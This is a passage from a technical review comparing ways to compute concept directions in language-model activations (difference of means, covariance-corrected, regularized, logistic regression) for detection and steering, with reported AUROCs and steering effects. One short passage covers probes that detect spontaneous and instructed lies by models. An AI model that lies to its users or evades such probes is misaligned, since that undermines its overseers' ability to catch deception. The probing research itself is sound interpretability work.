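The corrected direction is therefore proportional to (1, −0.8), and its cosine with *d* is 1/√1.64 ≈ 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. The second dimension does not separate the classes by itself, but it shares most of the first one's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second dimension from the first cancels much of that noise. The class averages stay 1 apart while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

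*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions coincide only if *d* is an eigenvector of Σ. Unequal variances can make the angle between them much larger. If two independent dimensions have variances 100 and 1, and *d* = (10, 1), the corrected direction is (0.1, 1) and its cosine with *d* is only 0.20. Both dimensions separate the classes by one standard deviation, but *d* points almost entirely along the first because values in that dimension are larger. Real activations have thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, so cosines near zero are not surprising.

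Logistic regression finds the corrected direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is plenty of data. With fewer examples than dimensions, the result depends on the penalty on large weights. For balanced classes, a very strong penalty moves the result toward the difference of means.

The estimator doesn't always matter this much. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on replies to 50 training scenarios per concept. The average cosine between the two directions for compassion was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty it was 0.94 and 0.80. The classes overlapped most where the cosine was lowest, and they suggest that logistic regression differs more from the difference of means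 when the classes are harder to separate.

For hallucination, the choice of direction had a large effect on detection. Using the same labels, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured an average AUROC of 0.834 for the difference of means *d*, 0.920 for a corrected direction and 0.952 for logistic regression. Removing *d* from the activations reduced detection to chance, which they take as evidence that a single direction dominates the signal. But this would happen for any concept that a linear probe can detect, because removing *d* makes the two class averages equal and leaves a linear classifier with nothing to learn.

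### The best detector and the best steering direction

The directions that Sadeghi and Becker compared, between the difference of means and the corrected direction, follow the formula

*w*_λ = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹*d*

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ controls how much of the correction to apply. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), and a very large λ gives almost exactly *d*. The added term also makes the inverse possible when there are fewer examples than dimensions. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension.

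The labels came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers, and from 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. To compare steering fairly, the strength of each direction was adjusted until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. Each direction was then measured by how far it moved the model toward true answers or positive words.

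Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

Most of this would follow if only movement along *d* changed the model's behaviour, because other directions would then work in proportion to their cosine with *d*. Toward the detection end of the family, that cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness at λ = τ, this predicts 33% to 38% of the full effect, which roughly matches the measurements except in Gemma, where the effect was 64%.

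When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, the sentiment direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. The best sentiment detectors had earlier seemed to steer as well as the difference of means, when the probes read up to 120 words of a review but the steering prompts contained only 24 words and an unfinished sentence. In Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite result for truthfulness, and the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the difference of means. The best steering direction was still closer to the difference of means than the best detector in all six cases. These effects are changes in probabilities, which may not change the model's answers.

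The corrected direction also steered poorly in the instruction conflicts. On four of them, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its usable replies without steering and 15.6% with the corrected direction. Steering with the average of four logistic regression directions, one from each conflict, raised this to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, the averaged direction reached 39.5%, while none of the four directions exceeded 26% alone. Averaging probably weakens whatever is specific to one conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the difference of means, although Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest it is the natural candidate.

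Directions that are far apart can also have similar steering effects, as the refusal directions did. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B with a probe direction, a sparse autoencoder feature and a directly optimized direction. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each turned most invented answers into replies that began like refusals. Only about a third became complete refusals, the same share as when Kazei forced the opening words. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour alone can't show what a vector represents.

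### What a comparison of definitions must hold fixed

A fair comparison of two definitions uses the same estimator and regularization for both, because changing only the regularization strength λ can turn a direction by more than 60 degrees. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only 0.000001 to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance of about 0.01 in the same Llama model on other texts, so the covariance correction in the instruction conflicts was probably close to full strength. This may be one reason the cosine was so low.

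Even the same estimator can create a difference between definitions if it uses the covariance. For example, two datasets could both have *d* = (1, 0), but with a correlation between the dimensions of 0.8 in one and −0.8 in the other. The corrected directions are then (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.22. Using the difference of means, or one covariance matrix for both datasets, avoids this problem.

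The directions being compared also have to come from the same layer and token position. Choosing the best layer for each estimator would have meant comparing directions from layers 14, 20 and 26 in Llama. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer and the choice of tokens explained little of the variance in their deception probes' scores, but probes with similar scores can have different directions. Token position can also affect scores a great deal. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found that probes detected spontaneous lies well from the reply but barely from the end of the prompt.

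Finally, both definitions need the same number of examples, and enough of them. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) computed sentiment directions from separate halves of the same data, with about 30 pairs of messages in each half. Across four models, the average cosine between the directions from the two halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English but only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, although probes could predict sentiment better than chance in both languages. Directions computed as a difference of means were more reproducible than those from logistic regression in all 23 combinations they could test.

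If two directions from the same definition have a cosine of 0.4, directions from two definitions of the same concept would also have a cosine of about 0.4. Researchers can measure this limit by splitting their own data, and should compare the cosine between definitions with it instead of with 1.
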